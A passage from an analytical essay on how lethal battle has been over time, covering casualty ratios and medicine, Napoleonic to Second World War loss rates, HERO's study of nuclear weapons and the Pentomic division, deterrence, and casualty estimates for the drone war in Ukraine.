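| American units, October 1918 | 5.24 | 16% |
| The same, without gas casualties | 3.7 | 21% |
| American units, July 1944 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Vietnam, hospital cases only | 3.2 | 24% |
| Vietnam, all recorded wounded | 6.4 | 13% |
| Iraq to July 2008, all recorded wounded | 9.3 | 10% |

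Other estimates of the improvement since Vietnam are somewhat larger. *Evaluation of the Impact of a Tourniquet Training Program* puts survival among American wounded at 80% in the Second World War, 84% in Vietnam and 90% in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Advanced bleeding control in combat casualty care* reports that the share of wounded who died fell by nearly half after Vietnam. The true fall was probably between a quarter and a half.

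The older figures are much rougher. *Topics of Public Interest*, a medical column from the First World War, puts the share of those struck in twelve Civil War battles who were killed at 16%, or 34% if every missing man was dead. The ratio of wounded to dead also varies a lot between battles. The history blog post *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021* gives about five French wounded per death at Austerlitz in 1805, but only 2.5 American wounded per death in the Battle of the Bulge in 1944–45, even though American doctors had antibiotics by then.

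### What medicine changed

Medicine's early gains were in reducing hospital deaths, which the first four rows of the table leave out. Surgeons began using antiseptics in the late 1860s, armies began storing blood for transfusion in 1917, and penicillin reached Allied troops in large quantities in 1944. About 14% of wounded Union soldiers in the Civil War died of their wounds, compared with about 4.5% of wounded Americans in the Second World War.

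Suppose that 22 of every 100 soldiers hit died on the field in both the Civil War and the Second World War. Another 11 would die later at the Civil War rate, for a total of 33, compared with another 3 or 4 at the Second World War rate, for a total of about 26. Eighty years of medical progress would then have cut the share of hit soldiers who died by roughly a fifth, while the daily loss rate fell perhaps tenfold.

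Later gains came from reaching the wounded before they bled to death. Fazal (2024) identifies blood loss as the major cause of preventable battle death in the US military after 1950. Helicopters began carrying wounded soldiers regularly in Korea and did so on a huge scale in Vietnam. In Iraq, according to *Tourniquets for the control of traumatic hemorrhage*, casualties at the American hospital at Balad often reached surgery in under an hour. Such speed depends on safe airspace and roads, which neither side in Ukraine can count on.

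Faster evacuation can make hospital care look worse even when it saves lives. Holcomb, Stansbury and colleagues recommended keeping three measures separate: the share of all wounded who die, the share who die before reaching care, and the share who die after reaching it. Suppose 20 of 100 wounded soldiers die before they reach a doctor, and 4 of the other 80 die in hospital. If helicopters get 10 of those 20 to hospital alive and half of the 10 die there, hospital deaths rise from 4 to 9, but total deaths fall from 24 to 19.

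The benefit of any one treatment is hard to measure. *Evaluation of the Impact of a Tourniquet Training Program* cites an estimate that proper use of tourniquets could prevent 7 of every 100 combat deaths. If 10% of those hit die, tourniquets would save less than one life for every 100 people hit. *Is the Use of Tourniquets More Advantageous than Other Bleeding Control Techniques* pooled nine observational studies with 3,410 patients and found hospital death rates of 4.0% with a tourniquet and 6.4% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospital deaths are a poor test, though, because a tourniquet matters most to people who would otherwise have died before reaching the hospital.

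### Weapons and armour

The share of casualties who die also depends on which weapon hits them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Conventional Weapons* (Bellamy and Zajtchuk) reports German records from the Russian front in which bullets killed 30% of the soldiers they hit, artillery shells 19% and mortar shells 8%. Bullets caused most casualties in the Civil War, and shells did in the Second World War. If bullets and shells had been as deadly in both wars as they were on the Russian front, the shift from bullets to shells alone would have reduced the share killed from about 29% to 23%. The recorded share hardly changed, so either the individual weapons had become deadlier or the early figures are too low.

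Armour affects both the loss rate and deaths per casualty. A helmet can prevent a casualty by stopping a fragment, or turn a death into a wound by slowing it. Suppose 100 soldiers are hit and 25 die, a ratio of three wounded to one dead. If vests had stopped 10 of the fatal hits, there would be 90 casualties and 15 deaths, and the ratio would rise to five to one without any improvement in medical care.

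Few infantrymen wore body armour before the Korean War, so it contributed almost nothing to the fall in loss rates between 1815 and 1945. Steel helmets, which armies issued widely from 1915–16, may have helped towards the end of that period.

### Does medicine make war look milder than it is?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others have argued that war is in decline, based partly on the fall in battle deaths. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal disagreed, arguing in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that wounds had become easier to survive, so war could have become less fatal without becoming less frequent. She credited preventive care, battlefield medicine, evacuation and protective equipment.

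Fazal's *International Security* policy brief, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, gives a historical ratio of about three wounded for each one killed, and between 10 and 17 wounded for each one killed among American forces today. Measured by deaths alone, armed conflict fell by 50% after 1946. When Fazal included estimates of the wounded, the decline was less than 20%, which she thought was probably too little to establish a trend.

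The problem affects which conflicts researchers count, since major datasets include only those that reach a set number of battle deaths. A war with 4,000 dead and wounded has 1,000 deaths if three soldiers are wounded for each one killed, but only about 364 if ten are wounded for each one killed. In the second case, a dataset with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would leave the war out.

In *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, Fazal concedes that rich countries have gained far more from medical advances, while most wars today are civil wars in poorer countries. But she argues that aid-funded immunisation and evacuation by groups such as the Red Cross have helped in poorer countries too. *Prehospital trauma care reduces mortality* (Murad, Larsen and Husum, 2012), a ten-year study of 2,788 patients in Iraq, offers some support for this. It found that a cheap network of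 paramedics without degrees saved lives even though journeys to hospital were long, but the patients included victims of traffic accidents as well as war.

The American ratio may also exaggerate the change. If modern lists include light wounds that older lists left out, part of the rise from 3 to 10 comes from changes in record-keeping. In *Is War Declining?*, Mogensen (2021) reports a broader estimate from Fazal's article, in which the ratio rose from less than 2 in 1750 to more than 6 today.

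Fazal accepts that battle deaths fell but disputes what the fall means. Defenders of the decline have mostly answered a different objection. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War. When other critics blamed bad data, *The Waning of War is Real* (Lacina and Gleditsch, 2013) argued that only very strong assumptions about measurement error could explain the trend away.

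*Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents data on wars from 1816 to 2014 in which total deaths per war stayed flat but fell relative to the size of the armies and populations involved. It calls this decline "overdetermined", meaning that there are more explanations than needed. Medicine, new styles of fighting and population growth could each have contributed.

Fazal's warning about death counts is convincing, but it does little to weaken Dupuy's argument, because his loss rates already include the wounded. Mogensen also quotes her finding that casualties fell even after she allowed for the wounded and for better medicine.

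### More soldiers out of reach

HERO estimates that 87% of a Napoleonic army carried a musket or served in the cavalry. Riflemen made up only 31% of an American corps in the Second World War. Counting two men for each machine gun raises that to about 42%. Most of the others drove trucks, operated artillery, repaired equipment or worked in headquarters, usually some distance behind the infantry.

If front-line soldiers had taken all the losses, and each had faced the same risk in both periods, this change alone would have cut the whole force's loss rate by a factor of two to three without making the infantry any safer. A reader commenting on *Fireside Friday* recalled from a history of El Alamein, a 1942 battle in Egypt, that front-line infantry suffered about as heavily there as on the Western Front in the First World War, but made up a much smaller part of the army. This is only a recollection,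 but it fits the estimate in Dupuy's handbook that an American company in action lost about a fifth of its men in a day.

### The end of the slaughter

Beaten armies in the sixteenth century lost so many men partly because soldiers who ran from pikes and swords could no longer defend themselves, and cavalry could easily catch them.

HERO's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. The share of soldiers killed or wounded was 30 percentage points higher for losers than for winners in the sixteenth century, 15 points higher in the Thirty Years' War, 6 under Frederick the Great and 5 under Napoleon. The gap therefore shrank by 25 points, more than the 20-point fall in the losers' own losses. Some of the gap must reflect how badly the losers fought before they ran, but the early decline can be explained without dispersion or better cover.

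The end of the slaughter can't explain much of what happened after 1815, because only five points of the gap remained by then. Later armies also took enormous numbers of prisoners. Surrender saved lives, but it doesn't lower a loss rate that includes prisoners.

### When soldiers stop fighting

Battles rarely end with everyone on one side dead. In a paper for HERO's study, the strategist Stefan Possony argued that a unit collapses when its morale breaks. He took the idea from Charles Ardant du Picq, a French officer who studied fear in battle and died in the Franco-Prussian War. On this view, weapons work mainly by frightening the survivors.

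Retreat could keep losses steady while firepower rises. Suppose a force retreats once it has lost 15% of its soldiers. If the enemy's weapons hit 5% of the original force an hour, it retreats after three hours. If they hit 15% an hour, it retreats after one. Either way it loses 15% that day, provided it can get away. Deadlier weapons shorten the battle, but the day's losses depend on how many the soldiers will tolerate.

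That fits the nineteenth century fairly well, since armies lost about 14% per battle in both the American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War, despite forty years of new weapons. Whole societies may have similar limits. *Fireside Friday* says gunpowder made open battles in West Africa and North America so deadly that people changed tactics to avoid them.

But Possony denied that armies have a fixed breaking point. A force might lose heart after few casualties, or fight harder after many. *Fireside Friday* cites an estimate that 37.5% of the insurgents in the Second Battle of Fallujah, in 2004, were killed. A constant limit also can't explain why daily losses fell so far between Napoleon's time and 1945. For that to happen, soldiers would have had to stop fighting after fewer losses, or take their losses over more days.

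Troops who came under heavy fire in 1944 could often stop, dig in and call for artillery, whereas a Napoleonic line had to keep advancing or run. This lowered losses whether it came from good tactics or fear, and we can't tell from the records how much each contributed.

### How far can the causes be separated?

Dodge's large armies had roughly thirty times the loss rate of an American corps in the Second World War. Medicine accounts for none of this gap, and the growth of support work might account for a factor of two to three. That leaves a factor of ten to fifteen for dispersion, cover, longer ranges, longer battles and soldiers' readiness to stop fighting, and nobody has found a reliable way to divide it among them.

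Medicine and armour matter much more in recent wars. *The Decline of Combat Casualties* (Tikuisis, 2015) puts annual American military deaths per 1,000 troops at peak strength at 25.8 for the main phase of the Korean War, 9.7 for Vietnam and 2.3 for Iraq. The rate therefore fell about fourfold from Vietnam to Iraq. If the share of those hit who died fell from 16% to 10%, better survival accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 has to come from fewer hits.

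This split is rough because armour contributed to both parts and American troop numbers in Vietnam were well below their peak for much of the war, which makes Vietnam's death rate look too low. The fall in hits is also weak evidence about American tactics, since the insurgents in Iraq had far less artillery than the North Vietnamese army.

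## Did nuclear weapons break the pattern?

No two armies have fought each other with nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945, killing roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, and no country has used one in war since. The low loss rates of later wars are therefore no evidence that soldiers could adapt to these weapons.

In 1964 the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) treated the atomic bomb as an exception. It found that no earlier weapon had changed the balance of power between countries through its lethality alone. The closest case was Hitler's threat to bomb cities, which helped Germany get its way at Munich in 1938. Within a year other governments doubted the threat enough to go to war, and bombing proved less decisive than many had feared. HERO thought the atomic bomb's mere existence was keeping a military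 balance in Europe, even though the Communist side had far larger ground forces.

HERO formally concluded that the exception applied only to "strategic" nuclear weapons, those meant for an enemy's cities and industry, and added that nobody had yet tested their effects in war. Dupuy repeated the exception almost word for word in his 1980 book, in a passage quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy’s Definitions of Lethality*.

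HERO was less sure about tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use against each other's troops. Some officers and scholars argued that people had always learned to cope with frightening weapons. A medieval pope had banned the use of crossbows against Christians, and early twentieth-century writers had predicted that machine guns and high explosive would make war impossible. HERO accepted these examples but pointed out that the argument depends on a law of nature that covers every weapon, however powerful, and that history does not show that such a law exists. It thought that two armies might start a tactical nuclear war and then find that neither could go on fighting.

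### What the area rule implies

HERO scored a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of those dropped in 1945, at 48.55 million on its lethality index, and a one-megaton bomb at 661.5 million. It assumed that blast would disable everyone within 1.5 miles of the smaller bomb and 5.5 miles of the larger, and ignored heat and radiation. The larger bomb releases fifty times as much energy but covers only about fourteen times the area, because blast spreads upwards as well as outwards:

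50^(2/3) ≈ 13.6

The table applies HERO's two rules of thumb to a Second World War corps of 100,000. The corps should occupy at least one square mile per million index points, and its reserves should be able to reach any part of that area within about four hours. The table assumes that the corps keeps its shape as it spreads out and that its reserves move at 15 miles an hour.

| Corps of 100,000 | Minimum area (square miles) | People per square mile | Hours for reserves to cross |
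|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 1,281 | 78 | 3.4 |
| Ten 20-kiloton bombs | 1,766 | 57 | 4.0 |
| One 1-megaton bomb | 1,942 | 51 | 4.2 |
| Ten 1-megaton bombs | 7,896 | 13 | 8.4 |

This is only an illustration, since the rule rests on four wars and an index with some arbitrary terms, but it suggests that the size of the bombs matters a great deal. The actual corps already occupied 1,727 square miles, so ten small bombs would hardly have changed its layout. One megaton bomb would push the corps past the four-hour limit, and ten would push it to more than twice the limit.

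A corps spread over 7,900 square miles could hardly fight as one body. It would cover a front of about 82 miles and a depth of 96, with one person for every 50 acres. Its howitzers reached less than seven miles, so most of the guns could not have supported most of the troops. An enemy could have overwhelmed one group after another before help arrived. HERO itself warned that the dispersal its rule called for might leave forces "relatively ineffective".

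### How much would spreading out and digging in help?

Dispersion does protect soldiers against a small number of bombs. By HERO's figures, a 20-kiloton bomb covers about seven square miles. A Napoleonic army of 100,000 occupied eight square miles, so one bomb could have destroyed most of it. If a Second World War corps were evenly spread, the same bomb would cover about 400 of its people. A megaton bomb, which covers 95 square miles, would cover about 5,500.

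But an enemy with enough bombs can use more of them. Eighteen one-megaton bombs have a combined blast area about as large as the whole corps area. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 warheads in 1955 to more than 18,000 in 1960, although many were much smaller than a megaton.

Digging in also protects soldiers. *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020) describes a 1953 test in Nevada in which eight volunteers crouched in trenches 2,000 metres from a 51.5-kiloton explosion. HERO's method implies that a bomb of that size would disable exposed soldiers out to about 3,300 metres. All eight withstood the blast, which suggests that a trench can cut the dangerous area by more than half. However, they knew exactly when the bomb would go off, and Byler thinks the radiation probably harmed their health later.

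In a paper for the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, Possony considered how a nuclear ground battle might be fought. Small nuclear weapons were expensive for their power, so he expected armies to save them for special targets and rely on ordinary weapons for sustained fire. Ordinary weapons lose their effect if the troops using them spread out too far, so he concluded that soldiers would have to protect themselves by digging deep shelters instead, which would probably lead the enemy to use larger bombs.

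Large bombs also endanger the side that uses them. A commander would want a powerful bomb in case the enemy moved before it went off, but a weak one if his own troops were nearby. Possony noted that defenders could exploit this by staying close to the attackers, which is almost the opposite of dispersion. He also thought a nuclear ground war might look more like the slow, methodical battles of 1916 than the fast German advances of 1940.

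### The Pentomic division

The US Army made the most ambitious attempt to reorganise for such a battle. In October 1956 General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, announced the "Pentomic" division, named for its five-part structure and the atomic battlefield. It replaced the usual three regiments with five self-contained battle groups, each larger than a battalion but smaller than a regiment. Taylor imagined them scattered like pieces on a checkerboard, with wide gaps between them. General Willard Wyman described small units miles apart on a battlefield 100 miles deep, close to the depth HERO's rule gives for ten megaton bombs.

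The groups were to stay apart until they had a reason to concentrate, then converge quickly in armoured carriers, attack after a nuclear strike and scatter again. The division had its own nuclear-capable howitzers and rockets. According to Carter (2015), in *The U.S. Army Before Vietnam, 1953–1965*, the new design cut the infantry division from 18,804 men to 13,748.

If a bomb destroyed one of its five battle groups, the division would lose a fifth of its infantry, compared with a third if it had been organized into three regiments. But an enemy could destroy all the infantry with five well-aimed bombs instead of three, so the protection was fairly modest.

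The Army also had its own reasons for wanting a nuclear role. President Eisenhower's defence policy relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, mostly by the Air Force and Navy, and by 1958 the Army received only 22% of the defence budget. Taylor hoped the new division would show that the Army was still useful. It is hard to say how much of the division's design was a response to the weapons and how much to the budget.

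The division depended on equipment the Army was still short of, especially armoured carriers and long-range radios. Small units had to hold wide fronts, and without nuclear support they had too little firepower. The Army had also moved much of the division's transport and supply to higher headquarters without strengthening those headquarters to match. Carter reports that many officers suspected the division was slightly better at nuclear war and much worse at every other kind.

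Nuclear weapons also made it harder to delegate. Scattered units needed junior leaders who could act on their own, but no one could fire a nuclear weapon without the president's permission. This rule covered even the Davy Crockett, a small launcher that the Army issued to infantry battalions from 1961. It had a range of one to three miles and poor accuracy, so its crews risked being caught in their own warhead's blast or radiation.

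The Pentomic design lasted a little over six years. Commanders had struggled to control five battle groups directly, and President Kennedy wanted forces that could fight limited wars without nuclear weapons. Between 1962 and 1964, the Army changed to divisions with three brigade headquarters and a flexible number of battalions. The Pentomic division's failure shows that preparing for nuclear war could leave an army less able to fight the wars it was more likely to face. But the division never fought an enemy, so its failure does not prove that armies could never have adapted to nuclear weapons.

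### Civilians could not disperse

Even an army that survived might have had little left to defend. In June 1955, NATO air forces simulated dropping 335 nuclear bombs over a few days, most of them on West Germany, in an exercise called Carte Blanche. Press reports gave an estimate of 1.7 million Germans dead and 3.5 million wounded, not counting fallout. Together, the dead and wounded would have been about a tenth of the country's population, and the estimated dead alone were several times the number of Germans killed by Allied bombing in the Second World War.

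Population density helps explain these figures. West Germany had more than 500 people per square mile, while a Second World War corps had 58 soldiers per square mile. A bomb that fell at random in the corps area would therefore have caught about nine civilians for every soldier. If the corps had spread over 7,900 square miles, the ratio would have risen to about forty to one. Evacuation would have reduced these ratios, but there was nowhere nearby to send tens of millions of people.

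Nobody knows how well a society could recover from such an attack. In another paper for the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, the historian Theodore Ropp noted that the countries that recovered from the world wars had massive outside help from undamaged places. A general nuclear war might leave no such places.

### What took the place of adaptation

The main protection since 1945 has come from preventing nuclear attacks, since nobody found a good way to fight through them. Dispersion and cover reduce the harm that an attack does. Deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, reduces the chance that it happens. In its simplest form, an attack is worth making only if:

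gain from attacking > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

If an attacker would lose 1,000 times what it hoped to gain if the victim retaliated, even a 1% chance of retaliation should deter it. So a threat can work even when the attacker doubts that the victim would carry it out. But the victim must have weapons left after the first strike, which is the main reason several countries keep some of theirs on submarines.

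Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, although North Korea and China had none during the Korean War and North Vietnam never had any. Concern about the Soviet Union was part of the reason in Korea. Ropp thought that political fears had restrained even tactical use and would continue to do so. Each decade without nuclear use has probably strengthened this restraint, because a country that used nuclear weapons now would face outrage from allies as well as enemies.

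Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have helped as well. In 1963 Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. Enriched uranium and plutonium are also hard to make, and the factories that make them are hard to hide.

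Nuclear deterrence depends on few actors owning the weapons, being able to identify an attacker, and the attacker having something to lose. A missile can be traced to its launch site, and a government wants to keep its cities and its hold on power. Deterrence is much weaker against someone who can strike anonymously or doesn't mind dying, and attackers using AI to develop cyber or biological weapons may be harder to identify.

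Deterrence also offers less chance to learn from failure. An army that attacked in the wrong formation in 1916 could try a different one a few weeks later, but two large nuclear powers may not get a second attempt if deterrence fails between them.

### Has it been luck?

The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it first appears, because there have been some close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that several American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

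These cases can also be read more reassuringly. Both men hesitated, perhaps because they understood what a nuclear war would mean, which is roughly how deterrence is supposed to work. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

The years without nuclear war put only a loose upper limit on the risk, as a rough calculation shows. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so rival powers have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 10%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much above 3% a year, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of almost zero. The difference matters because a steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of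 nuclear war within a century.

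## How deadly is the drone war in Ukraine by historical standards?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the largest European war since 1945. It has become the first war in which small drones cause most losses on at least one side. Both armies use drones to watch the front and attack what they find there. Many are FPV (first-person view) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. If armies still adapt to deadlier weapons as they did between 1815 and 1945, loss rates in Ukraine should be no higher than in earlier wars. Whether they are higher depends on which rate is used, and on figures that both governments have reason to distort.

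### Who counts the losses?

Russia last published a death toll in September 2022, and each side inflates the other's losses, according to PBS's *Report warns combined casualties in Russia’s war on Ukraine could soon hit*. Ukraine's General Staff issues a daily estimate of Russian losses that does not separate the dead from the wounded. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) reports that the estimated total reached 1,658,374 on 1 December 2026.

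The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers many published estimates of Russian casualties "wildly unrealistic", partly because they don't distinguish total casualties from soldiers who will never return to the battlefield. Russia also sends wounded men back to the front (Meduza, *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII*, 2026), so the same man can become a casualty more than once.

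Western estimates are usually lower. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put Russian casualties at about 1.4 million by June 2026, including as many as 450,000 dead. It put Ukrainian casualties at 525,000 to 625,000, including 125,000 to 150,000 dead. In February, a former senior Western official gave much lower figures of 1 million Russian casualties and 250,000 to 300,000 Ukrainian ones, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 8, 2026* (2026).

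Recruitment estimates offer a rough check on Kyiv's count of Russian casualties. Irish Examiner's *Russia ‘losing 6,000 more troops in Ukraine each month’* cites Western officials who estimate that Russia recruits about 1,000 soldiers a day and loses about 6,000 more a month than it recruits. This implies roughly 37,000 casualties in a 31-day month, about 12% below Kyiv's figure of 42,020 for August 2026. The check is independent only if the officials did not base their estimate on Ukrainian data.

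The evidence on Russian deaths is better because it comes from Russian records. The Russian news outlet Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers collect names from relatives' posts, local news and official statements. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) puts the number of deaths they had confirmed by 7 December at 292,000. This is a minimum, since many deaths never become public. Mediazona publishes a random sample of entries that anyone can check. Such checks could expose false entries but not missing ones.

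In November 2026 hackers gave journalists the death records of Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reduced about 45 million overlapping records to 11.7 million unique deaths from all causes since 2021, checked them against the list of names, the probate registry and court rulings, and concluded that the data were genuine.

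Mediazona and Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, estimated from the leak that Russia had registered 490,000 military deaths by the end of September. Other outlets got between 474,000 and 499,000, so this figure seems fairly solid. The full toll is less certain because it includes missing soldiers whose deaths nobody has registered yet. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares three estimates: 611,000 by iStories, 670,000 by Novaya Gazeta Europe and more than 720,000 by Meduza itself. They differ because each outlet modeled registration delays in its own way, and iStories left out everyone a court had declared dead.

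| Source | Up to | Russian casualties | Russian dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian General Staff | 1 Dec 2026 | 1,658,374 | not given |
| McCabe | June 2026 | 1.4 million | up to 450,000 |
| Former Western official | Feb 2026 | 1 million | not given |
| Mediazona, names only | 7 Dec 2026 | – | 292,000 |
| Mediazona and Meduza, registered deaths | Sept 2026 | – | 490,000 |
| The same, with the missing | Sept 2026 | – | over 700,000 |

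### How many casualties do drones cause?

Ukraine's defence ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). If the General Staff's count of Russian casualties stood at about 1.2 million at the start of the year, it rose by roughly 380,000 over the same period. By Ukraine's figures, then, drones caused almost 80% of Russian casualties in that period.

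The Debrief's *Russia Has Now Lost More Troops in Ukraine Than in Every War*, a summary of McCabe's report, mentions higher estimates, of more than 90%. Mick Ryan, an Australian military analyst who visited Ukraine in October 2025, cautions in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for more resources. Assigning each casualty to one weapon also hides how weapons work together. A drone may find a soldier whom a shell then kills, or attack one whom shelling has forced out of his trench.

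### A daily loss rate

Vladimir Putin said in December 2025 that Russia had about 700,000 troops in Ukraine, according to DW. The number has probably changed little since, because recruitment has roughly kept up with losses much of the time.

| Period and source | Russian casualties a day | Share of 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, NATO official | 950 | 0.14% |
| Mid-2026, McCabe | 1,000–1,130 | 0.14–0.16% |
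| August 2026, Kyiv | 1,355 | 0.19% |
| November 2026, Kyiv | 2,270 | 0.32% |
| 8 November 2026, Kyiv's record day | 2,980 | 0.43% |

According to Dupuy's handbook, an American army of 250,000 in the Second World War lost 0.3% of its men per day of engagement. That rate is a quarter lower than the rate for a corps of 90,000. If it fell by another quarter for a force of 700,000, the expected rate would be a little over 0.2%. By this rough estimate, Russia's daily loss rate was lower than that of an American army of the same size until the summer of 2026, and higher in November. The Soviet army of the Second World War is a higher benchmark, because its units lost about three times as large a share of their men per day of battle as American units did.

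The yearly casualty rate looks much worse than the daily one. A NATO official estimated that Russia had 400,000 casualties in 2025, or 57% of a force of 700,000. That is higher than Germany's yearly rate in either world war (45% to 47%) and not far below Russia's in World War I (63%). There is fighting somewhere in Ukraine nearly every day, so a low daily rate adds up to a high yearly one.

Ukraine's rate appears to be far lower. President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's armed forces at about 880,000 in January 2025, though this included troops all over the country. McCabe's totals average 330 to 390 Ukrainian casualties a day since the invasion began, or about 0.04% of that force. McCabe also estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for most of the war. Nobody has checked Ukrainian losses against leaked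 records as journalists have for Russia, so the 8:1 ratio is much less certain than the Russian death toll.

### The risk to assault infantry

Most of the 700,000 soldiers drive, repair things, fire guns, fly drones or hold quiet sectors. Nobody outside the Russian army knows how many take part in assaults, so there is no reliable loss rate for those who do. If a tenth of the force, 70,000 soldiers, served as assault infantry and took 80% of the 1,100 daily casualties, they would lose 880 a day. That is 1.3% of their number, eight times the rate for the whole force. In 80 days, their losses would equal the size of the entire group.

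These soldiers attack in groups of two to four, or sometimes alone under a blanket that hides their body heat, according to CSIS. They often have to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to reach their positions. Russian commanders use some of them to find Ukrainian defenders. When the Ukrainians open fire, the Russians map where the shots came from, bombard that position and send more infantry. These tactics spread soldiers out, but commanders also deliberately expose some of them to fire.

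Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, put Russian deaths at 20,000 to 25,000 a month in January 2026 (Fox News, *Russia losing massive 25,000 troops monthly*). That is at most about 830 a day along a front of 1,000 kilometres. Russian military bloggers estimate that a soldier who reaches certain parts of the front can expect to live 20 to 35 minutes (CBS News, *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*). Given Rutte's figure, this can be true of only a small minority, no more than a few hundred soldiers a day.

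Losses are also concentrated in a few places. Zelensky said that about 200 Russians a day were dying near the city of Dobropillia in October (Rushton, 2026, *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*). The average for the whole force therefore understates the danger to some infantry, for whom battle may be at least as dangerous as it was for infantry in the world wars.

### How thinly do the armies hold the front?

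Both armies are spread thinner than those of 1918 or 1944. Ukrainian brigades commonly hold 15 to 30 kilometres of front. The table compares these brigades, assumed to have 3,000 soldiers each, and the whole Russian force with the typical corps of 100,000 soldiers in HERO's 1964 study.

| Force | Soldiers per kilometre of front |
|---|---|
| Corps, First World War | 5,650 |
| Corps, Second World War | 1,620 |
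| All Russian troops in Ukraine | 700 |
| Ukrainian brigade | 100–200 |

The brigade's figure leaves out supporting troops from other units, so it exaggerates the contrast. The figure for the whole Russian force is a fairer comparison and is still less than half the density of 1944. A Ukrainian infantry squad covers perhaps 70 to 200 metres of front. HERO's Second World War corps had about ten riflemen for every 20 metres, though many were further back or in reserve.

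Gaps between Ukrainian positions can be as wide as 1,000 metres, and according to Ryan's paper for CSIS, there is usually no second line behind them. This departs from the modern system's defence in depth. Drones now do much of what those deeper positions did, striking attackers before they arrive and after they pass.

The belt in which they do so is known as the kill zone. Ryan found in October 2025 that vehicles could hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front. By mid-2026, according to The Debrief, the kill zone reached roughly 19 to 40 kilometres from the front. It may have grown between the two reports, or the sources may define it differently. An American 105mm howitzer of 1944 had an effective range of about 11 kilometres, and a French 75mm gun of 1918 about 7. Heavier guns reached further in both world wars, but their crews could rarely see a single truck or soldier that far behind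 enemy lines.

### Biddle's case that little had changed

Stephen Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 article for *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the results were mostly familiar despite some new tools, because both sides had adapted. They had found technical countermeasures, such as jamming the satellite signals that guided American rockets. They had also dispersed, dug in and hidden, which he thought mattered more.

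He supported this with loss rates for tanks. In the first year and a half of the war, Russia and Ukraine each lost more than half the tanks they had started with. In 1943, Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and the Soviet Union lost 109%. In 1944, Germany lost 122% and the Soviet Union 80%. Losses could exceed 100% because factories kept replacing tanks during the year. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

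Biddle also estimated that artillery caused about two casualties per hundred rounds in the First World War and three in the Second. For Ukraine he got about eight, by taking the Ukrainian defence ministry's total for Russian casualties and assuming that artillery caused 85% of them. He described this as steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year since 1914, and so as evolution rather than revolution.

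Three points are not enough to show a steady trend. Casualties per hundred rounds grew by roughly 0.04 a year between the world wars and by roughly 0.06 a year between 1943 and 2022. The 2022 figure of eight also depends on Kyiv's count, and would fall to about five if Kyiv had overstated Russian casualties by half. Still, eight is a high rate against troops who were spread much further apart than those of 1944. Gunners had evidently become much better at finding their targets. This supports part of Biddle's argument, because the same guns would presumably have caused far more casualties if troops had not dispersed and taken cover.

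The tank figures have a different problem. A low loss rate can mean that tanks survive well or that commanders no longer risk them, and the second explanation has become more important since 2023. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) lists 2,091 Russian casualties but only 14 tanks lost for 24 November. Its total for the war is 12,507 tanks, about four times as many as Russia had in service at the start. That would mean losing close to 90% of that initial number each year. Analysts who count only photographed wrecks get a much lower total.

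Biddle's measures of lethality also predate the shift to drones. When he wrote, artillery still caused the large majority of casualties, but three years later drones did. Both sides in Ukraine built tactics around small drones in a fraction of the 20 years that HERO thought typical. This fits Biddle's general claim that armies adapt, but his figures from 2023 can't show whether they adapted enough, and some writers doubt that they did.

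### The price of ground

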